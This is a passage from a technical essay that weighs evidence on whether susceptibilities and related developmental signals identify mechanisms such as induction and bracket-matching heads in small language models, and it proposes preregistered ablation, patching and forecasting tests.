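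Susceptibilities have features of both categories. Researchers intervene by making many small random changes to a head's weights, but then measure how two losses vary together across those changes. The result is evidence about the effects of those weights. Grouping heads or tokens by these results adds an association, and researchers still have to test whether the group works as a unit.

Ablation has weaknesses of its own. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines ablations of single heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on a copying task similar to induction. It concludes that neither a positive nor a negative result is sufficient evidence by itself. Researchers need to check that their code removes what they intend to remove. They need a continuous measure of performance that still has room to get worse, since accuracy already at its floor cannot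 show further damage. They also need to compare the head with matched controls, on data that was not used to select it.

The ablations in the 3M model meet some of these conditions. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured loss, which is continuous, and ablated every head in the same way, so each head can be compared with the others in its layer. But they labelled each head from the tokens that its ablation affected most, and they report no separate set of tokens for confirming the labels. This matters little for induction heads, which are also identified by their attention patterns, but more for the multigram heads, whose labels depend heavily on that selection.

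### The cases side by side

In the table, "independent" means that researchers obtained the causal evidence without relying on the developmental signal to judge the outcome.

| Case | Signal | Causal evidence | Independent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit, 3M model | Susceptibility | Ablation; retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Timing of the two induction heads, 3M model | Local learning coefficient | Ablation | Yes | Yes |
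| N-gram heads, 3M model | Both | Ablation | Yes | Partial: grouped, but individual roles unclear |
| Dyck heads, 3M model | Susceptibility | Ablation | Yes | Partial: three heads in a group of five |
| Nested brackets, 3M model | Local learning coefficient | Path patching | Yes | Yes, in one seed |
| Individual tokens, heads 0:0 and 1:2 | Susceptibility | Ablation | Yes | No |
| Two parenthesis algorithms | Susceptibility of the whole model | Retraining | Yes | Yes in direction; the predicted cause held in one case of two |
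| Spacing and delimiter fins, 3M model | Susceptibility | Retraining | Mostly no: judged by the map | Undecided |
| Clusters, Pythia-14M | Susceptibility | None | – | Undecided |
| Bracket circuit, Pythia-1B | Measures related to the local learning coefficient | Ablation; patching | Yes | Partial: overall trend, weaker for the circuit |
| Induction heads in billion-parameter models | Participation ratio | Ablation of some heads | Yes | Partial: early but unspecific |
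| Physical grids | Susceptibility of the whole model | Retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Finite automata | Susceptibility | None needed: full designs known | Yes | Yes |

Five of the 13 cases agree without a qualification about direction or cause, but they test different signals and different claims. The inference from induction to spacing tokens or markup concerns whether susceptibilities in language models reveal the components behind a mechanism. The successes on physical grids and parenthesis strings used susceptibilities for the whole model, so they could not identify components. The nested-bracket result used the local learning coefficient instead. Finite automata do not process natural text and did not learn from it.

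Only the three rows for the induction circuit, the n-gram heads and the Dyck heads test the claim directly. The n-gram heads are not a separate trial, because the component that separates the induction heads from the other heads necessarily groups those others together. That leaves one clear success and one ambiguous result. The comparison of individual tokens also used susceptibilities and ablation, but it tested the stronger claim that the two measures agree token by token.

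Spacing comes closer to having independent evidence than its row suggests. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that at step 8,500, head 0:0 spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text. They called it a "space head" and suggested that this behaviour might explain why its local learning coefficient had diverged from those of the other multigram heads. Wang, Baker and colleagues saw spacing tokens form a separate cluster at step 9,000, so the two observations may be connected. But an attention pattern is not causal evidence, and head 0:0 had largely lost this one by the end of training, when the fin was complete, so the head is unlikely to explain the finished fin.

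The undecided cases shouldn't count as successes just because their patterns are easy to recognise. Biderman and colleagues point out that selective neurons, which respond to particular output classes, once seemed a promising way to understand networks, but later studies found that these neurons harmed performance and were a remnant of early training. They also warn that an explanation can seem convincing when researchers check it only on the data that produced it. Researchers have found the fin and the clusters only in models trained on the Pile, and they also measured the susceptibilities on text from the Pile.

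### What one success says about the success rate

Let r be the share of a language model's mechanisms that susceptibilities would correctly identify. If researchers tested n mechanisms at random and the method succeeded every time, the probability of that record would be rⁿ. The usual 95 per cent lower bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

r = 0.05^(1/n).

| Straight successes | Lower bound on r |
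|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 0.81 |

One success in one trial is therefore compatible with a method that works on only 5 per cent of mechanisms. To show at this level of confidence that it works on at least 80 per cent, researchers would need 14 successes in a row. If one trial failed, they would need 22 trials in total.

Counting the bracket result as a success raises the lower bound to 0.22, and counting it as a failure lowers the bound to about 0.03. The data do not support a high success rate in either case. They also do not support a low one, because a perfect method would produce one success too.

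The four seeds show that the method finds induction reliably in this architecture, but they don't count as four trials here because r concerns different mechanisms. The calculation also assumes that researchers picked the mechanisms at random. They picked induction because it was well understood, so even the bound of 0.05 is generous. There is also no agreed way to list a model's mechanisms, so it is hard to say what a random selection would be.

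### A worked example with three hypotheses

The lower bound ignores any theoretical reason for expecting the method to generalise. Bayesian reasoning can take such reasons into account by starting with a probability for each hypothesis and updating it as evidence comes in. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose that one of three hypotheses about susceptibilities is true:

- **General:** they reveal most mechanisms, including diffuse ones.
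- **Sharp mechanisms only:** they reveal mechanisms that form abruptly and depend on a few heads, but usually miss others.
- **Noise:** their groupings have nothing to do with mechanisms.

Suppose also that a reader starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three hypotheses. Success on induction is very likely under either of the first two and very unlikely under the third. To update the probabilities, the reader multiplies each one by the likelihood of success under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.742.

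| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood of success on induction | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.51 |
| Sharp mechanisms only | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.49 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The result nearly rules out noise but barely separates the other two hypotheses, "general" and "sharp mechanisms only". Whatever their starting probabilities, the odds between them shift by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began by thinking them equally likely would still think them almost so.

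Now suppose researchers test a diffuse mechanism. Let the probability of success be 0.8 if the method is general, 0.2 if it works only on sharp mechanisms, and 0.01 if it is noise. A success would raise the probability that the method is general from 0.51 to about 0.81, and a failure would lower it to about 0.21.

A success of this kind multiplies the odds of "general" against "sharp mechanisms only" by four. With these numbers, about 26 more successes on mechanisms like induction would have the same effect. Repeating the induction test in more seeds would add even less, because outcomes in different seeds are closely related.

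The existing bracket result cannot replace that test, even if the match is genuine. In the 3M model, head 1:5 handles simple brackets mostly by itself, so a method that worked only on concentrated mechanisms could also have found it.

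## What a successful out-of-sample prediction would look like

An out-of-sample test needs an agreed standard of success. Circuit researchers and the developers of susceptibilities do not share one, because they mean different things by "structure".

### Two standards of evidence

Circuit researchers name particular components and ask for evidence that interfering with them changes a behaviour. Baker and colleagues instead define internal structure as condensed-matter physicists do, as whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside disturbances. They also use a narrower definition, under which structure is the mathematical pattern in the table of susceptibilities.

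Researchers can be wrong about what causes a set of responses, so a definition that names the cause needs further testing, while one that only describes a pattern in the table needs just reliable measurement.

The developers present their approach as a complement to circuit research. *Patterning* distinguishes a model's state from its sensitivity. Circuits and sparse autoencoder features describe the state, meaning the activations on a given input, while susceptibilities measure the model's sensitivity to changes in the data. On this view, a failed ablation test would not show that the sensitivity measurement was wrong.

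It would still count against the stronger claims. Wang, Baker and colleagues say that finding components with coordinated responses is a way to discover "their collective computational function". Gordon and colleagues suggest that two uses of an opening parenthesis involve different mechanisms. Both claims are about what components do, so ablation and patching are fair tests.

The standards differ most for a diffuse behaviour, such as the 3M model's prediction of spaces. Under the response standard, a pattern in the susceptibilities counts as structure if it recurs on new text and in new seeds, even if nobody knows which heads produce it. The spacing fin nearly meets this standard.

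To meet the causal standard, researchers must find something whose removal harms predictions inside runs of spaces more than other predictions. It could be a set of ten heads, or a set of directions in the residual stream that many heads write to, like the record of open brackets that Ji and colleagues removed in Pythia-1B. If all 16 heads contributed equally, no set of heads would stand out from others of the same size, but removing the right directions could still have this selective effect.

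### Why ablation is an imperfect judge

Ablating one head can have almost no effect when several heads contribute to the same prediction. Suppose four heads each add 2 points to the score of the correct token, which would otherwise tie with its only rival. If the correct token leads by d points, the loss is log(1 + e^−d).

| Heads removed | Lead of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |
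| 1 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.693 |

Removing any one head raises the loss by about 0.002. The four individual effects add up to 0.009, but removing all four heads together raises the loss by 0.693, about 80 times as much. The lead falls by 2 points for each head removed, so it is a better measure than the loss when the model is very confident.

The heads in this example do not adjust to one another's removal, but some components in real models do. Baker and colleagues describe this as self-repair, in which later layers counteract the effect of an ablation in an earlier one. Self-repair is related to heads that work against a prediction, such as a head that inhibits copying, which McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Suppose one head adds 3 points to a token's score, and a later head subtracts 2 points whenever that token is already ahead. Removing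 the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1 point.

Self-repair needs a later layer, because heads in the same layer all read the same input and cannot adjust to each other's output. Layer 1 of the 3M model has no later layer to compensate. Pythia-14M has six layers, so self-repair is a more serious problem there.

Ablation also produces unusual activations, so some of what looks like compensation could be later layers responding to inputs unlike any in training. Baker and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda, who speculate that "self-repair" may be the wrong description for this reason.

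Several precautions reduce these problems:

- Researchers can remove sets of components as well as single ones, which exposes shared work.
- They can use resample ablation, which keeps each output within its normal range. All the replacements for a set should come from the same passage, so that they fit together.
- They can patch between closely matched contexts, which changes less of the unrelated information.
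- They can repeat an ablation while holding later components at their original outputs. The difference between the two results shows how much the later components changed the effect.

### Fixing a prediction about opening brackets

Clusters C81 and C241 in Pythia-14M, which separate the opening parentheses of functions from those of multiple-choice options in mathematics problems, are well suited to a complete test. If different components help with the two uses, the susceptibilities should show which ones before anyone runs an ablation.

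For each component C, researchers would average the susceptibilities over each cluster and subtract:

d_C = χ_C(function) − χ_C(list) = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_function − ℓ_list],

where ℓ_function and ℓ_list are the average losses on the two clusters. The average loss L has cancelled out, which removes the difficulty that a single susceptibility is relative to the average token. A negative d_C means that disturbances of C which harm the model overall tend to harm function brackets more than list brackets.

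The four components with the lowest values would form the predicted function set, and the four with the highest would form the predicted list set. Gordon and colleagues divide each component's susceptibilities by their standard deviation, which can change the ranking, so researchers would have to decide beforehand whether to do the same. They should publish both sets before running any ablations.

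Pythia-14M has only 24 attention heads, so the 32 measured components presumably also include its six MLPs and the two matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The two matrices are unsuitable because removing either would disable the whole model, so 30 candidates remain.

### Choosing the held-out text

The test needs text that was not used to form the clusters. Researchers should classify the brackets in that text by a written rule, such as whether a function name comes before the bracket or an option letter comes after it. If they used susceptibilities to choose the examples, the test would partly depend on the signal it is meant to check.

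They would then pair each function bracket with a list bracket that is similar in three respects:

- **Token:** both must be the same opening parenthesis, not a combined token.
- **Frequency:** a parenthesis must follow the preceding token about equally often in the training data.
- **Loss:** the intact model must predict both about equally well.

Matching on loss is especially important here because an apparent difference in mechanism might otherwise be only a difference in confidence. An opening parenthesis is almost certain after a multiple-choice question and a double space, but after "Let p" the text could continue with a parenthesis or with "be".

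New mathematics problems from the same source would be an easy test, because a computer program generated them from templates. A second held-out set should come from other sources, such as function calls from code and lettered lists from legal documents. Good results on the mathematics problems alone would support a claim about those templates but not about function calls in general.

### Removing the predicted components

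Researchers would replace the outputs of each predicted set and measure how far the parenthesis's lead over its best rival falls. Each set must harm its own group more. Both parts of this requirement are necessary, as these invented results show:

| Set removed | Fall in lead, function brackets | Fall in lead, list brackets |
|---|---|---|
| **Selective components** | | |
| Function set | 1.2 | 0.4 |
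| List set | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Fragile function brackets** | | |
| Function set | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| List set | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The function set gives the same results in both cases. But in the second case, the list set also does more damage to function brackets, so predictions of those brackets may simply be easier to disrupt.

Patching between the two uses provides a separate check. Researchers would run the model on a function bracket but replace the function set's outputs with those it produces on a matched list bracket, where the correct next token is also a parenthesis. If the same components promote the parenthesis in the same way for both uses, the swap should barely reduce its lead. If the function set promotes it only after function names, the replacement outputs will lack that contribution and the lead will fall.

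A closer match would be two problems that differ only in an earlier definition. The first might define p(b) and then ask for a value of p, while the second defines p as a number. If the function set carries the relevant information, copying its outputs from the first problem into the second should make a parenthesis more likely.

### Comparing with chance and simpler predictors

There are 27,405 ways to choose four components from 30. In a model this small, researchers could ablate every set of four and see exactly where the predicted sets rank. They should compare sets with the same number of MLPs, since removing an MLP may do more general damage than removing a head.

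The full search would also identify the most selective set for each use. If researchers chose among all 32 components at random, the probability that two sets of four would share at least three members is

[C(4,3) × C(28,1) + 1] / C(32,4) = 113/35,960 ≈ 0.003.

With 30 candidates, the probability of sharing three of four by luck is about 0.4 per cent, so that much overlap would be good evidence against luck. Sharing only two would not be, because that happens by luck about 7 per cent of the time.

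A successful prediction should beat simpler methods as well as chance. Token frequency and loss may predict how much an ablation worsens the model's prediction of each token, even though they don't identify components. For each ablated set of components, researchers could fit that relationship on tokens outside the two groups being compared, then check whether the ablation's effects on the two groups differ by more than the relationship predicts.

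Gradients are a stronger rival because they identify components. A gradient measures how the loss on a token responds to a tiny change in each weight, so researchers could choose the components whose gradients differ most between the two uses. In related work, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients and found that within most groups, the model was predicting the same token. Gordon and colleagues, who discuss this work, add that the two kinds of grouping would be formally related if the loss were nondegenerate, meaning that no direction of change in the weights left it unchanged.

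Susceptibilities take far more computation than gradients. For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws with 55 steps between draws, or about 22,000 sampling steps for each component and 700,000 for all 32. A single backward pass per token gives the gradients for all the components. If gradients identified the same sets, the prediction about brackets would still be correct, but there would be little reason to use susceptibilities to make it.

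### Success, failure and no verdict

Researchers should agree on the verdicts before seeing any results. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice.

| Verdict | Required result |
|---|---|
| Success | Each set harms its own group more on both held-out sets of text; both rank in the top 1 per cent for selectivity and share at least three members with the best set; patching agrees; gradients do worse |
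| Failure | The search finds clearly selective sets, but the predicted sets are no more selective than typical ones |
| No verdict | No set of four is selective, too few brackets can be matched, or different replacement methods disagree |

Results between these categories would be partial evidence. For instance, if the predicted sets ranked in the top 10 per cent, the susceptibilities would contain some information about the mechanism but would not identify it reliably.

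A failure would be convincing only if the procedure can detect a known mechanism. Researchers should therefore run it on induction in the same model, using attention patterns to identify the induction heads independently. If the procedure missed those heads too, the ablations could be at fault.

The third verdict prevents a diffuse mechanism from counting as a failure or a success by default. If 20 components contribute equally, no set of four will stand out. Researchers could then remove larger sets, or directions in the residual stream, but they would need a new prediction and new text to test it on.

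C81 and C241 are also a favourable pair, because Gordon and colleagues chose them to illustrate how the model separates two uses of one token. Drawing pairs at random from all the clusters that share a token would give a fairer estimate of the success rate. A clear success on this pair would be only one trial, and it would take 14 straight successes to support a success rate of 80 per cent. Trott's study used nine seeds of Pythia-14M, so researchers could also check whether the result holds when the mechanism occupies different heads.

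Published work contains only parts of this test. Gordon and colleagues report the clusters but not the ablations. Ji and colleagues report ablations of a bracket circuit in Pythia-1B and signals related to the local learning coefficient, but they did not use susceptibilities to choose which components to ablate.

### Predicting when a mechanism will form

A developmental signal should also let researchers forecast development. Biderman and colleagues treat prediction as the first of three signs of progress towards a science of training, followed by intervening in a training run and designing one to produce chosen properties. They would like researchers to forecast a model's properties before training finishes, and ideally before it starts.

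Forecasts of this kind already exist for induction heads, but they do not use a developmental signal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted straight segments to each model's prefix-matching curve and took the first bend as the onset. They found that the number of training updates before onset is approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

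where B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the number of tokens in a sequence and T is about 574,000. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve it.

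The 3M model shows how such a formula can fail in a new setting, even with a correlation close to 1. Its training used about 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, so the formula predicts an onset near step 1,400. The model's prefix-matching scores rose mostly after step 8,500, about six times as late. The formula may still hold within its own range, because the 3M model is much smaller than the models used to fit it and has only a tenth of their usual vocabulary, which Aoyama and colleagues expect to affect the timing.

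A forecast also needs a precise definition of onset. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many stretches of training text contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. In *Patterning*, by contrast, extra weight on induction tokens made the heads form sooner. The results may be compatible, since a steeper curve reaches any given height earlier even if it starts at the same time.

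For a mechanism other than induction, such as bracket matching, a fair test would work as follows:

1. Train several models and choose a rule that converts an early change in the signal into a forecast of when bracket accuracy will start to improve.
2. Train about a dozen new models with different batch sizes, so that the onset moves.
3. Record each forecast before accuracy begins to rise.
4. Compare the errors with those of a formula fitted to batch size alone.

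The signal passes if its errors are clearly smaller. Changing the batch size matters because, when only the seed changes, a researcher might predict the onset well just by repeating the one from the last run, as with Trott's previous-token heads.

In the closest published result, the local learning coefficient correctly ordered the two induction heads in the 3M model, but the training run had already finished. Xu's participation ratio rises before induction emerges but is not specific to it.

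### Predicting how a data change will affect behaviour

In this kind of test, researchers use susceptibilities to choose a change in the training data, retrain the model and measure its accuracy, loss or some other behaviour. A new shape in the map of susceptibilities, the main result of the delimiter-growing experiment, would not count as the outcome.

The prediction also has to go beyond common sense. Removing function calls from the training data will obviously make the model worse at them. Researchers should instead change the weight of other tokens that the susceptibilities associate with the function set, then predict that the model's performance will drop more on function brackets than on list brackets.

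Influence functions are the natural method to compare against, because they directly estimate how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on a test example. Baker and colleagues show that one form of influence function is a special case of susceptibility that measures the test loss rather than a component's contribution. If influence functions predicted the outcome equally well, measuring individual components would have added nothing to the forecast.

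One reasonable design would use 20 data changes, each with a predicted direction. Random guessing would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. The susceptibilities would pass if they predicted at least 15 directions correctly and got more right than influence functions did.

The parenthesis experiment in *Patterning* comes closest to such a prediction. It measured the outcome in the model's behaviour, and both data changes had the predicted effect. But with only two predictions, guessing by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Wang and Murfet also say that the connection between the quantities they target and a model's later behaviour needs further study.

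Hitchcock and colleagues' grid experiment also passed a behavioural test, but neither result concerns particular components.

### Changing the tokenizer

A new tokenizer would help separate mechanisms from effects of tokenization, which may partly explain why spaces are prominent in the 3M model.

The clearest experiment would train two copies of the 3M architecture on the same text with different tokenizers. The first tokenizer would split every run of spaces into single spaces, and the second would give each common length its own token. An eight-space indent would then take eight predictions in the first model and one in the second, where the options would include separate tokens for four spaces, eight spaces and so on.

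If the spacing fin comes from a general response to repeated tokens, it should largely disappear in the second model, where runs of spaces no longer repeat a token. If it comes from a mechanism that tracks indentation, the second model should still have components that help it predict the right length of indentation.

Heads will not occupy the same positions in the two models, so researchers would need to calculate new susceptibilities for the second. They would use these to predict which components matter for indentation, then ablate those components. The prediction passes if the ablation harms the model's choice of indentation length more than it harms predictions of other tokens with similar loss, and more than ablating random components does. To compare the two models, researchers should add up the loss over the same characters, because the models split the text into different numbers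 of tokens.

Existing results only partly meet this standard. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for four-space and eight-space indents in Pythia-14M, but its tokenizer can encode each length as a different token, so the clusters may reflect token identity alone. Comparing Pythia-14M with the 3M model does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the models also differ in size and architecture.
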